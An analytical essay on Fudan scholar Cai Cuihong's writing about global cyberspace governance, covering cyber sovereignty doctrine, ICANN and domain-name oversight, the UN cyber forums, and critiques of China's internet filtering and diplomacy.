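# Cai Cuihong on Global Cyberspace Governance, Cyber Sovereignty and China's Approach

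## Cai Cuihong and the dispute over who governs cyberspace

Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) is a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai who has written about the politics of the internet since 2001. Her main subject is cyber governance, or cyberspace governance, which means the rules, institutions and practices by which states, companies and other groups manage the internet and conduct on it. China, Russia and many developing countries want states to be in charge of this, usually through the United Nations, while the United States and most of its allies prefer to share the job with companies, engineers and civil society. Cai has studied this dispute for most of her career and has also taken a side in it, as one of the scholars who explain China's position to foreign readers.

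According to Fudan University's staff profile, *CAI Cuihong* (2022), Cai took two degrees in biophysics at Fudan, worked in its Foreign Affairs Office from 1996 to 2001, and completed a doctorate in international relations in 2002. In the abstract of *试论网络对当代国际政治的影响* (2001), an article from her student years, she wrote that the network was weakening state sovereignty and making it relative, which may surprise readers who know only her later work. Her books include *U.S. National Information Security Strategy* (2009), *Cyber Politics in U.S.-China Relations* (2019, in English 2021), *Global Cyber Governance* (2024) and *Cyber Governance in China* (2025). She works at Fudan's Center for American Studies and, according to the author's note to her *全球人工智能治理* (2025), is deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

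Cai's institutional ties and funding bear on how to read her work. Her institute, Fudan's Institute of International Studies, is a key partner of China's foreign ministry for policy research from 2025 to 2027, a status it displays at the top of its website. State money has paid for much of her work. The National Social Science Fund and the education ministry supported the research behind *网络空间的中美关系* (Cai, 2012), an article on US–China relations in cyberspace. The national fund also supported *全球数字治理赤字* (Cai and Li, 2024) through a grant to study digital sovereignty from the standpoint of the "holistic national security outlook", Xi Jinping's security doctrine. China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quoted Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of Cai's AI centre, supporting digital sovereignty just after China had submitted a position paper on it to the UN.

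Cai has also been a visiting scholar in the United States, at Georgia Tech in 2002, Berkeley in 2007 and Yale in 2026. An older profile, Fudan University's *Cai Cuihong*, lists a 2007 State Department-sponsored fellowship on US national security.

State grants commonly fund social science in China, and they don't by themselves show that anyone dictated a conclusion. Her texts are better evidence, and they vary. Cai (2017), in *网络空间命运共同体*, explains the "community of shared future in cyberspace", Xi's 2015 name for a jointly governed internet. The article treats interpreting the idea as urgent and spends several pages answering foreign doubts about it. The 2012 abstract is more detached. It describes two rivals who risk a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, though its remedies include accepting cyber sovereignty (a state's supreme authority over the networks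 and data in its territory). It seems fair to read her as an informed advocate when she writes about China's intentions, and as an ordinary political scientist when she writes about why states behave as they do, since anyone can check her claims about state behavior against events.

### Two models, and the case of domain names

In the multilateral model, states negotiate and decide, usually through the United Nations. Governments share the work with companies, technical bodies and civil society in the multistakeholder model. The difference is clearest in the oversight of domain names, which was for years the most bitterly disputed issue.

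To find the number that belongs to a web address, a computer starts from a single authoritative list of top-level domains such as .com and .cn. Whoever edits this list, called the root zone, decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them. For years an American researcher, Jon Postel, managed these assignments with US government funding. In 1998 the job passed to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit company in California. ICANN worked under contract to the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve each change to the root zone. The US government let the contract lapse in October 2016. Since then ICANN's board has answered to a community of registries, engineers, businesses, user groups and governments. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board can reject their consensus advice by a 60 per cent vote of its members.

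Supporters of the multilateral model object most to that last rule, because it lets a company board overrule governments, which answer for what happens to their citizens. In Huanqiu (2015), Shen Yi argued that states differ in technical ability but have equal rights, including a right to jurisdiction over the infrastructure that keeps the global network running. Figures from Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, strengthen the argument. The internet had about 200 million users in 1998, mostly in North America and Europe, and 3.2 billion by the end of 2015, of whom 2 billion lived in developing countries. By then, the people who set up the institutions were a small minority of those who depended on them. *A Debate on Multi-stakeholderism vs. Multilateralism* makes the related complaint that a system meant to put all participants on one level has not stopped the US government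 and American companies from becoming "more equal than others".

The opposing argument starts from who runs the network. Private firms own most of it, engineers understand it, and both can act faster than a treaty conference. *The Global Commission on Internet Governance* (2014) says in its abstract that technology had so far outrun governing institutions' capacity to respond. There is also a political argument, which I think is stronger and would be hard to make without the events of 2022.

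That February, after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the system working for everyone. A body in which states vote might have found it harder to treat the request separately from the wider conflict.

The 2015 complaint is therefore partly outdated. Wang Sixin, another of the experts in Huanqiu, objected specifically to American control over the allocation of top-level domains, and the formal part of that control ended ten months later. The point about jurisdiction still holds, because ICANN remains a Californian company under American law. Its managers chose to refuse the request in 2022, so Russia has no guarantee that they would refuse the next one.

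### The UN forums

A separate UN track deals with the conduct of states in cyberspace, such as hacking and attacks on power grids, but not with domain names. Cai constantly refers to three forums on this track when judging China's role.

| Forum | When it ran | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE) | Six groups between 2004 and 2021 | Experts from 15 states at first, 25 by the end | Consensus, in closed meetings |
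| Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) | 2019–2021 and 2021–2025 | All UN member states | Consensus |
| Global Mechanism | Permanent; first plenary in July 2026 | All UN member states | Consensus |

The first two forums overlapped because of the split between the camps. In late 2018 the General Assembly adopted both an American-backed resolution that set up another GGE and a competing Russian-backed resolution that created the OEWG. For two years both forums worked on much the same questions. The OEWG then carried on alone, and its final report in 2025 set out the design of its successor, the Global Mechanism. China Daily describes the mechanism as the UN's first permanent, institutionalised platform for multilateral dialogue on how states use information technology.

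Companies and civil society groups can apply to attend the OEWG's successor, as they could the OEWG, but they have no part in decisions, and a single government's objection can keep an applicant out. So these are multilateral bodies in the ordinary sense, but because they decide by consensus, a majority of developing countries cannot outvote the United States or China.

### Why camps form

The dispute is among the three parties named in the title of Cai's *The Cyberspace Governance amid the Interaction of States, Markets and Society* (2013). Technical experts ran the early internet and settled its problems among themselves. When governments came back later, others already held the positions of authority.

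Her later articles help explain why they came back. The 2017 article points out that finance, electricity, energy storage and transport had all moved onto networks, which made the network's security a national concern. The abstract of *网络地缘政治* (Cai 2018), an article on geopolitics, lists the growing power of sovereign states among the things that give cyberspace a geography. She contrasted this with the view of 1990s scholars that the traditional state was obsolete. Her own 2001 abstract had leaned somewhat towards that view, so her emphasis had changed considerably by 2018.

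Once states are back, actors can group together on at least four grounds: shared interest, competition, identity and risk. Interest is the simplest, since firms and governments that earn money from cross-border services want data to move freely. Competition unites actors against a common rival. Identity covers political values and a sense of belonging, and risk covers threats that no one can handle alone. The same two countries can have reasons both to compete and to cooperate. The 2012 abstract describes China and the United States as competing over the right to govern cyberspace while common threats such as cybercrime push them to cooperate.

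A treaty conference in Dubai in December 2012 offers a reasonable test. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, were revising an old treaty and disagreed over whether it should cover the internet. Eighty-nine states signed and 55 did not. The United States and the European Union's members stayed out, while Russia and China signed, much as a theory based on political identity would predict. But Brazil, Mexico and South Korea also signed, and India and Kenya did not. Identity alone can't explain that split, so any explanation has to include the other motives. Unless something ranks them, though, the four motives will fit almost any line-up, which makes them more useful for describing a camp than for predicting who will join it.

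The camps disagree about who holds power, who should make the rules, what form the rules should take and how far they should reach. In the case of domain names, these are separate disputes. The dispute over power was about Washington's approval of changes to the root zone. The dispute over who makes the rules is between governments and ICANN's mixed community. On form, one side would like a treaty, while the other is content with contracts and bylaws. The dispute over reach is about whether "internet governance" covers only names and numbers or also content and security. The end of the American contract in 2016 settled part of the dispute over power and left the other three largely unchanged, which may be why it did so little to reconcile the camps.

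By 2023 Cai was gloomy about where all this had led. In the abstract of their article *系统性困境与方向选择*, Cai and Zhang Luyao (2023) named three trends that together were slowing governance: bloc formation (cooperation in closed groups that exclude others), securitisation (treating an issue as a matter of national security) and fragmentation (the splitting of the internet or its rules into parts that do not fit together).

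### Four kinds of power and shared responsibility

On who holds power, the 2017 article is more specific. Cai borrows from the political economist Susan Strange the idea that power is diffusing away from states, and from the political scientist Joseph Nye the observation that states now share it with multinational companies, criminal groups, terrorists and individuals. She then assigns a kind of power to each type of actor:

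- International organisations and intergovernmental bodies have systemic power.
- States and governments have instrumental and structural power.
- Private companies and technical elites, who stand for the market, have meta-power.
- Civil groups and individuals, who stand for society, have advocacy power.

Cai does not define these terms, so the reader has to rely on their usual meanings. Instrumental power is the use of resources to make another actor do something. Structural power, in Strange's sense, is the ability to shape the framework within which others must act. Cai may be using meta-power roughly as the political scientist J. P. Singh did in the early 2000s, for the way information networks change the identities and interests that actors bring to a negotiation. Advocacy power is presumably the power to persuade and campaign. Systemic power is harder to define, but a body like the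 UN can at least shape the agenda and procedures for everyone.

The pairing of actors and powers is not very convincing. ICANN belongs with the technical elites and so should have meta-power, but deciding which top-level domains exist is a clear case of structural power. Cai also writes that every node in the network is a centre of power, then observes a few lines later that well-placed links attract the largest crowds and give the pages behind them more power. The second observation describes concentrated power, and it fits the dominance of a few large platforms much better than the first does.

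Cai's argument from the list is more persuasive than the list itself. She argues that responsibility should match power, and that because power is spread across several kinds of actor who depend on one another, only shared responsibility can cope with the threats. That premise is hard to reconcile with the view that governments alone should be in charge.

She describes the holders of all four kinds of power as a community of responsibility for governing cyberspace, and she wants states and other stakeholders to meet security threats jointly. Although she insists in the same article that states remain the main actors, her position is not purely multilateral, because it gives companies and civil society a part in governance. The UN forums give them at most a minor role.

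This does not break with official thinking, though. In Huanqiu, a Chinese state media outlet, Lang Ping likewise called for governments, international organisations, internet companies, the technical community, civil groups and individual citizens to play their part. Cai has made a similar argument about China itself. In the abstract of *Evolution of Internet Governance in China* (2022), Cai and Dai reject the view, which they attribute to Western scholars, that the government dominates the system. They describe three stages: a non-governmental one, a period of government control, and then coordination among many actors. Coordination is weaker than shared authority, however, because a ministry can consult companies on every rule and still make every final decision.

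Sharing responsibility internationally raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide who handles which issue. If governments decide, they can claim any issue they care about, and the arrangement becomes multilateral on the issues that matter most. If responsibilities instead follow existing practice, ICANN and the large American companies keep their current positions, which leaves China's original complaint unresolved.

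## Her defence of cyber sovereignty

Cai holds that the state decides how cyberspace is governed within its borders, a position she took some years to reach.

Cai was already worried about sovereignty in 2001, when she described it as the stake in a gamble that most countries were losing. She wrote that governments could no longer control the spread of information, and that blocking a piece of news had become very difficult. She thought some of this was healthy, because citizens could watch their officials more closely and because a monopoly on information easily leads to bureaucracy and dictatorship. But she also wrote of "information colonisation" and "information hegemony", since developing countries were losing far more sovereignty than rich ones, which had better technology and set the standards.

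By 2012 China and the United States were openly at odds over control of the internet. Google had pulled its search engine out of mainland China two years before, and Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had made unrestricted internet access a priority of American foreign policy. Cai traced such conflicts to the contradiction between states' desire to regulate what happens online, as they regulate everything else on their territory, and the openness of the network, which lets information cross borders through any connected computer. She proposed that the two governments recognise each other's right to regulate, because a government that is less afraid of a rival controlling it through the network has more reason to cooperate.

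She wrote in that article that every political system instinctively uses hidden control to strengthen its citizens' loyalty, including monopolising information, controlling the media and restraining political participation. This is franker than anything in her 2017 and 2018 articles.

The 2012 article also called cyberspace a global commons, like the high seas and outer space. This is hard to reconcile with a defence of sovereignty, because no state can be sovereign over a commons. In 2018 Cai dropped the idea and wrote that cyberspace was at most a domain with a global character. She calls the 2013 Snowden leaks, which exposed American surveillance of both allies and rivals, the catalyst for the return of geopolitics. The network had also changed. In 2001 she had thought that nobody could divide cyberspace by territory, but she now described filters that did so using internet addresses.

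### What the doctrine includes

The fullest statement of the doctrine is *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice* (version 3.0, 2021), which eight Chinese universities and research institutes launched together. Cai was one of the ten experts behind it, along with Lang Ping and one foreign scholar, Nicholas Tsagourias of Sheffield. It's a group text, so not every sentence in it is hers. The experts define cyber sovereignty as a state's supreme authority at home, and its independence from others, over the facilities, people, conduct, data and information on its territory. Four rights follow:

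- **Independence.** A state chooses its own path of development, model of governance and internet policies, free from outside interference.
- **Equality.** Every state takes part in international governance and rule-making on the same footing.
- **Jurisdiction.** A state makes laws for online activity on its territory, administers them and judges cases under them. It can also reach conduct abroad that has a real and substantial connection to it.
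- **Defence.** A state can build up its cyber security and protect itself against outside infringement, within the limits of the UN Charter.

States are also obliged not to break into each other's networks, interfere in each other's affairs, or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful operations. At home they must protect users' lawful rights and promote openness and freedom while keeping order.

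The most contentious term is "information". Hardly any government denies that a state has authority over cables on its own soil, but many deny that this gives it authority over the information those cables carry. The English version is slightly milder on this point than the Chinese. In the Chinese version, the state "protects, manages and guides" the spread of information online according to law. In the English version, it "can regulate" online content in accordance with national and international law.

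Version 3.0's ban on intrusion is also stricter than Cai's earlier position. It treats unauthorised entry into another state's networks as unlawful, whatever its purpose. In 2018, Cai objected to the American indictment of five Chinese officers for hacking companies, writing that all states spy to some degree and that international law does not single out economic espionage.

### Territory, UN texts and American practice

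Cai's 2018 argument for cyber sovereignty starts with geography. Undersea cables come ashore, satellites need ground stations, and data centres need enough electricity nearby to run thousands of servers. Users also live in countries, and Cai borrows a ranking from David Clark of MIT that puts people first in importance, ahead of information, software and hardware. Because the infrastructure and its users are all within some state's territory, that state's law can apply to them.

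That is enough to refute the 1990s idea that the internet lay beyond government, but it doesn't settle which government should prevail when several have a claim. If an American company stores a customer's email in Ireland, Ireland has a claim because the server is there, and the United States has one because the company is American. Tai and Zhu (2022) point out in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty* that the American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US companies to disclose data for investigations even when they store it abroad. Cai accepts both the location of data and its ownership as grounds for jurisdiction, but she doesn't rank them. Version 3.0 recommends restraint and reciprocity, which will help only if the two governments are on good terms.

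Cai next argues that the United Nations settled the matter long ago and that China merely restates the UN position. She relies on three texts but uses only part of each.

The earliest comes from the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting in Geneva in 2003, where governments declared that deciding public policy on internet matters is "the sovereign right of States". Cai reports this strong language fairly, but it is the first item in a list. Later items give companies an important role in the internet's technical and economic development and also give civil society a role. In the declaration's preceding paragraph, governments called for management that is multilateral, transparent and democratic, with the full involvement of all these groups. Elsewhere in the declaration, they reaffirmed everyone's right to receive information "regardless of frontiers".

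The other two texts are the GGE reports of 2013 and 2015. In 2013 the experts, who included an American and a Chinese member, agreed that sovereignty applies to how states use information technology and to their jurisdiction over the infrastructure on their territory. Cai quotes both parts of this sentence, but Version 3.0 omits the part about infrastructure. Neither mentions the next paragraph of the UN report, where the experts wrote that security efforts must go hand in hand with respect for human rights. The 2015 group repeated the point about sovereignty and told states to respect UN resolutions on privacy and on human rights online. Cai's quotation from 2015, about respecting each state's sovereignty "in cyberspace", is a loose paraphrase. The experts wrote that states must observe sovereignty, among other principles, in their use of information technology.

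Hao Yeli, a retired Chinese major general, writes in *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017) that the GGE agreed each country has judicial power over the information its domestic infrastructure carries. The GGE wrote about jurisdiction over the infrastructure but did not mention the information.

These texts support more of the doctrine than territorial jurisdiction alone. Equality and non-interference are in the 2015 report, self-defence is in the UN Charter, and the 2003 declaration gives states authority over public policy. The texts don't support independence in the strong form, in which a state's choice of internet policy is nobody else's business. The governments that affirmed sovereignty attached human rights to it in the same documents. Version 3.0 mentions human rights only once, in a quotation from a 2016 summit of the BRICS countries.

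The experts also cite the Netherlands, Germany, France, Finland and New Zealand, all of which have stated that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. These governments were mostly concerned with hacking by other states. The list omits Britain, whose attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that international law contained no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations short of intervention.

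Cai also argues that the United States acts on the idea of cyber sovereignty. Washington has never endorsed the idea, because the term clashes with its advocacy of internet freedom. Her evidence includes Obama's national cyber security plan of 2016, Trump's 2017 order on federal networks, the congressional investigation of Huawei and ZTE, and a 2013 law restricting purchases of Chinese equipment by four government bodies. She also quotes James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said in 2016 that internet governance should fall under national sovereignty.

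Most of this shows a government protecting its own computers, which no one disputes. Her comparison with Chinese filtering is weaker still. She says the United States does similar filtering with different content, and her example is Carnivore, an FBI system that became public in 2000. But Carnivore copied the traffic of people under investigation and did not stop anyone from reading anything. A better example of the United States restricting which foreign platforms its citizens can use came after she wrote. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, on national security grounds, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

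Tai and Zhu sensibly argue that no government now defends an internet without states, so the dispute is about how much states may intervene and in what ways. Germany, like China, worries about foreign hardware in its critical infrastructure, and European authorities enforce bans on Nazi symbols, but this does not mean Germans would accept Chinese censorship. Cai is right that American practice contradicts the most absolute American rhetoric, but this proves only that some state sovereignty over the internet is normal.

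### Can a sovereign state belong to a shared community?

In 2017 Cai addressed the objection that China's support for cyber sovereignty, which gives each state supreme authority over its networks, conflicts with its call for a "community of shared future". As she presents it, a sovereign in the tradition of Machiavelli and Hobbes may use almost any means to pursue its interests, so foreigners could reasonably doubt that a state so attached to sovereignty is sincere about community. She adds a Marxist version of the objection, based on Marx's expectation that political power would disappear in a true community.

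Cai answers that the critics treat sovereignty as absolute when it is relative. States limit themselves and voluntarily transfer some of their authority. She says that China, by proposing the community, has to some extent already accepted such a transfer. She replies to the Marxists that the nation-state is a stage humanity has to pass through, and that building the community will take a long time.

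Cai also argues that cyber sovereignty and the community of shared future in cyberspace depend on each other. Sovereignty is the precondition of the community, because states remain its main members and will cooperate only if they have an equal say. The community in turn protects sovereignty, because no country can deal with cybercrime or terrorism alone. She calls this relationship a dialectical unity, a phrase that Cai (2021) used again in the title of an article, *The Dialectical Unity of Cyber Sovereignty and the Community of Shared Future in Cyberspace*.

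The argument is less circular than it looks, because the members of the European Union were acting as sovereign states when they gave up some powers by treaty. The 2012 article also supplies a mechanism, which is that mutual recognition reduces fear. But Cai doesn't say which powers China would give up, who would receive them, or who would decide that a state had claimed too much. Other states can't rely much on a limit that a state sets for itself and can lift whenever it likes.

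China's filtering of foreign websites is a good test of her defence of cyber sovereignty. The filters work mainly where Chinese networks connect to foreign ones. When a browser looks up the IP address of a blocked site, the filters return a false one. They also drop traffic to blocked servers and cut connections that contain forbidden names.

This is fairly easy to defend as an exercise of territorial jurisdiction. The equipment is in China, Chinese companies run it, and people elsewhere can still use Facebook. But even blocking aimed only at people inside China has sometimes affected users abroad. In March 2010 an engineer in Chile found that a copy of one of the internet's root servers, in Beijing, was giving users outside China false answers for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The server's Swedish operator took the copy off the global network.

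Filtering is harder to defend by the standard of Xi's community of shared future in cyberspace. One of his five proposals for building it is a platform for cultural exchange online. Yet Cai wrote in 2012 that blocking Facebook and Twitter had created a barrier between the American and Chinese publics. In 2018 she added that the split between Google and Baidu affected markets and cultural values as well as habits. By her own account, then, filtering does some harm to the community. If sovereignty is relative, one would expect it to be limited here, perhaps by a published list of blocked sites or a right of appeal. Cai proposes no such limit, and observes that many of the Western countries that once criticised China now filter too.

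Human rights law shows what a limit might look like. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict expression by law when necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. In 2011 the UN committee that interprets the covenant said that restrictions should generally target specific content and generic bans on particular sites are incompatible with it. By that standard, China could block a page that sells stolen card numbers but not all of Facebook. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it isn't bound by the standard.

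### Critics and replies

Hao lists the main foreign objections to cyber sovereignty in order to answer them, namely that it will fragment the internet, that it restricts free speech, and that it sidelines everyone except governments. She proposes dividing sovereignty by layer. States should share authority over infrastructure, where common standards matter most, and adapt their control to local conditions on the middle layer of platforms and applications. She treats sovereignty as untouchable at the core, which covers the regime, law, political security and ideology.

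Cai denies that respecting sovereignty means cutting up the network, and argues that the internet was never as unified as people imagine because language and habit already divide it. She cites figures taken from the traffic-measuring firm Alexa in 2016, which showed that 98.3 per cent of the users of China Daily's English website were in China and only 0.4 per cent in the United States. But these figures reflect what people choose to read. An American can open China Daily at once, while a reader in Shanghai has to get round a filter to see Facebook.

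Her texts are weakest on free speech. In 2012 she argued that an unregulated network encourages extreme individualism and destructive political participation, and that the United States used internet freedom as a weapon against China's political system. The second claim has some basis, since Clinton had announced $25 million for tools to get round censorship. But a foreign government's motives don't determine what Chinese citizens are entitled to read. Version 3.0 obliges states to protect "lawful" rights, but lets each state define which rights are lawful. Hao says that China was forced to build its firewall, but she at least promises that the country will scale it down as security improves, trust deepens and democracy matures. She sets no date, and leaves China to judge when the conditions are met.

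Eric Rosenbach and Shu Min Chong, replying to Hao for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019, strongly doubted that a layered scheme built on self-restraint would prevent excessive state interference. They added that no model of governance can excuse a government for denying people privacy and human rights. Facebook shows why their doubt was reasonable. As a platform, it belongs on the middle layer, where Hao wants joint administration, but China blocks it for reasons of political security, which belong to the core. The outcome therefore depends on which layer a case is assigned to, and Hao leaves that decision to the state. Near the end of her article, she also says that governments must lead on the middle layer after all.

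Cai has a better answer on the exclusion of other groups, because her 2017 account of shared responsibility gives companies and civil society a real role. Version 3.0 also calls for both multilateral and multi-party participation. But the four rights belong only to states, so a company or user group has no claim under the doctrine if a government refuses to let it take part.

Academic critics have complained mainly that the doctrine lacked detail. Jinghan Zeng, Tim Stevens and Yaru Chen studied the Chinese debate in *China's Solution to Global Cyber Governance* (2017) and found the concept underdeveloped. Version 3.0 partly addresses this criticism. By 2021 the doctrine included four rights, four obligations and an account of how sovereignty applies to hardware, technical standards, applications and society. But the experts also accept that states may disagree about what counts as a violation,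 and they leave hard cases to be decided by context. Tai and Zhu report that China had never officially defined the norm and that foreign specialists had interpreted it in several incompatible ways. Cai and her colleagues could answer that the meaning of sovereignty has always developed over time. Version 3.0 opens with the claim that this meaning expanded from land to sea and air, and now to networks, as technology changed. This defence is reasonable for a young concept but weak for a principle that the same experts call legally binding.

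Tai and Zhu explain the vagueness by tracing cyber sovereignty to a much older Chinese habit that they call "compound sovereignty", in which political actors attach the word "sovereignty" to a new area of policy to assert the state's authority there and make it legitimate. The habit grew out of China's experience with foreign powers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Most foreign writers instead attribute cyber sovereignty to China's authoritarian system. In a database of Chinese journals, Tai and Zhu counted nine uses of the term "cyber sovereignty" in 2012, the year of Cai's article on US–China relations, and 144 in 2017. Its use in the People's Daily peaked at 44 in 2016 and fell to 13 by 2019.

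Cai's career fits this reading well. She was early to use the term "cyber sovereignty", she wrote about "data sovereignty" in 2013, and her language of information colonisation in 2001 comes from the history Tai and Zhu describe. That worry appeared in her work more than a decade before the People's Daily began using the term "cyber sovereignty", which suggests that she was not simply repeating an official line.

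Her texts allow two replies. The first is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is right. Tai and Zhu don't claim otherwise, and they say that an authoritarian government can use the idea for its own purposes. The second is that the habit has spread. Version 3.0 lists "technological sovereignty" and "digital sovereignty" as European terms coined in Brussels in 2020. Tai and Zhu acknowledge the European concerns but maintain that China put sovereignty at the centre of its internet diplomacy earlier and more consistently than any other major power.

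## How she judges the UN processes and China's contribution

Cai gave her own account of what China's internet diplomacy had achieved in two English articles from 2018, *Global Cyber Governance* and *China and Global Cyber Governance: Main Principles and Debates*. In the abstract of the first, she credits China with significant contributions to reform over the previous decade, made through a "patch-work" approach, which she doesn't define there. She adds that China will keep to cyber sovereignty while promoting freedom, democracy and transparency in cyberspace in an "incremental, stable and reasonable way". The abstract includes no measure or dates, so almost any pace of change would satisfy that promise.

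Five years later she was much less hopeful about the system that China was supposed to be reforming.

### The 2023 diagnosis

When Cai and Zhang finished their article in November 2023, they thought every route to agreement had stalled or was producing little of substance. They listed the GGE and the OEWG at the UN, the US–China talks on cybercrime, and the Paris Call, a French-led declaration from 2018 open to companies and civil groups as well as governments. Meanwhile, low-level attacks, influence campaigns and cyber operations tied to real wars were becoming more dangerous.

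This assessment was a little too bleak even then. In July 2023 the OEWG had agreed on how to run a global directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. But that was a modest result for two years of meetings, and the assessment was right that the US–China talks had lapsed.

Cai and Zhang divide bloc formation into two kinds. In a functional bloc, states that can't get worldwide agreement on a practical problem start with the partners they can agree with. A purposive bloc serves deeper political and security aims and is more exclusive. Cai and Zhang accept securitisation in moderation, since governments have real things to protect, but object when officials stretch national security to cover technical standards or supply chains. Their definition of fragmentation concerns rules and comes from an article on environmental treaties. Rules are fragmented when norms,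 treaties and organisations multiply in one field until a universal arrangement becomes hard to build. The signs are parallel treaties, states joining different ones, and low participation.

The first two trends reinforce each other. Governments that see the network mainly as a security problem turn to their military allies, and the resulting camps make outsiders look more threatening. Both trends add to fragmentation, because each camp writes its own rules and each government puts up barriers in the name of security.

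Cai and Zhang trace each trend to three kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | Bloc formation | Securitisation | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Rich and poor countries differ too much in technology to cooperate easily | Attackers are hard to identify, so everyone feels unsafe | Old and new systems of internet addresses don't fit together |
| Institutional | Existing bodies suit the subject badly, so states turn to like-minded partners | States act alone and build up their cyber forces | Without a global framework, each country makes its own rules |
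| Competitive | Geopolitical rivals divide the network along political lines | States that don't trust each other prepare for the worst | States protect their own companies with technical barriers and data laws |

They advise using the technical problems as topics for cooperation, adapting the institutions and containing the competition. They regard institutions as amplifiers that seldom decide the outcome, so in practice it depends mostly on great-power rivalry.

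The scheme is tidy, but it classifies the causes more than it explains the trend. Cai and Zhang don't measure any of the causes or look at a case where one was missing to see whether the trend weakened.

I'd say the same of their claim that governance had reached a "direction-selection stage", in which the three trends were visible but governments could still reverse the damage. They don't say how anyone would know that the stage was over. The claim would fit any later improvement or decline, because governments could be said to have either used the opportunity or missed it.

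### How a police treaty becomes a camp

Cai and Zhang's main example of a functional bloc is cooperation against cybercrime. Police forces working across borders need to agree on what counts as a crime, who has jurisdiction and how to hand over evidence, but there was no global agreement on these points. So European countries and the United States cooperated under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, and Arab states cooperated under their own treaty. Cai and Zhang think such treaties solve real problems in the short run, but that the groups will drift apart if they go long without coordinating with each other.

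The Budapest Convention shows how this can happen. It set up an arrangement for sharing evidence, which became the subject of a contest between camps. An outside state needs the members' agreement to join and must accept a text it did not help write. Russia refused to join, mainly because it objected to a clause that in some cases lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking its government. In 2019 Russia proposed that the UN draft a new treaty, and the General Assembly agreed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States and the EU's members voted against.

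### America's blocs and China's

Cai and Zhang's examples of purposive blocs are all American-led. They include the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a series of trade agreements, and the April 2022 Declaration for the Future of the Internet. Cai and Zhang describe the declaration as a small Western circle that the United States formed with traditional allies. That description is too narrow, because about sixty governments joined at the launch, including Argentina and Senegal.

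Their examples of excessive securitisation are also American. They accuse Washington of misusing emergency-powers laws since Trump's first term to put dozens of Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. They also accuse some states of causing division through "decoupling", citing the Chinese government's 2022 white paper. The English text published by China Daily (2022) accuses "some countries" of creating "schism and confrontation in cyberspace".

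China belongs to groups that meet much the same definition. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, found that China often builds support for its ideas in small organisations whose members share its values before taking them to the UN. The best example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. In 2011 some of its members submitted a code of conduct to the UN that stressed sovereignty in cyberspace, and most Western states rejected it.

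Cai and Zhang attribute China's cooperation with Russia to the two countries' matching views on what cyberspace is and how to govern it, and they praise how well the countries work together in multilateral forums. They present this cooperation as evidence that China can bring the camps together, even though it is a coalition of like-minded states.

### Bridge, rule-maker, provider of solutions

Cai and Zhang give China three roles. The first is to be a bridge between the camps, connecting East with West and rich countries with poor ones, by reviving or extending its dialogues with the United States, the EU, Russia, south-east Asia and the Arab states. The second is to be a rule-maker, using its strength in fields such as 5G and artificial intelligence and the bargaining power of a market of 1.067 billion internet users. The third is to provide solutions by sharing technology, money and experience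 with developing countries, partly by building 5G networks through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

The first two roles conflict. A country can act as a bridge only if other states see it as reasonably neutral, but a country that uses its market size to shape the rules is a party to the negotiation.

The third role has a drawback for the countries that receive the help. Chen and Gao cite estimates that China is involved in digital infrastructure projects in about 80 countries and has invested $79 billion in them. Once a country has built its network with one company's equipment, switching is expensive, so Chinese technical standards are more likely to spread there. A government that can't afford a network on its own may still think the deal is worthwhile. Cai and Zhang present providing solutions mainly as a way to give poorer countries a more equal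 say, but it also gives China influence over the rules.

### Do China's own restrictions count as fragmentation?

Cai and Zhang take their classification of fragmentation in the internet itself, as opposed to the rules about it, from a 2016 report for the World Economic Forum by William Drake and others. Technical fragmentation includes faults in domain name lookup and the blocking of virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections many people use to get round filters. Political fragmentation includes excessive regulation and obstacles to moving data across borders. Commercial fragmentation includes companies blocking content by region.

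China's restrictions closely fit the technical and political categories. Its website filters interfere with domain-name lookups, and its regulators forbid unlicensed VPNs. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, operators of critical infrastructure must keep personal and important data inside China unless they pass a security assessment. Cai and Zhang warn governments against excessive demands of this kind, but they name two American laws in the article and no Chinese ones.

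Cai and Zhang could reply that only *excessive* regulation counts and that China's is moderate. China did loosen its rules on sending data abroad in March 2024. But this reply would let each government judge its own moderation, which they don't let Washington do.

Great-power competition, the cause they most want governments to control, also can't explain why China began blocking foreign websites. The blocking started in the 1990s, some twenty years before the American measures they complain about.

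Cai's latest book on the Chinese system, *Cyber Governance in China* (2025), may be franker. According to the description on her institute's website, it analyses the "strengths, deficiencies, and consequential impacts" of China's policies, and one of its five main chapters, about fifty pages long, assesses the system's maturity and challenges and makes recommendations. The description does not name any of the deficiencies.

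### The cybercrime convention

Cai and Zhang did not mention that a UN committee had been negotiating the new cybercrime treaty since early 2022. Those negotiations were the best test of their diagnosis at the time, and the result was better than a reader of that diagnosis would have expected.

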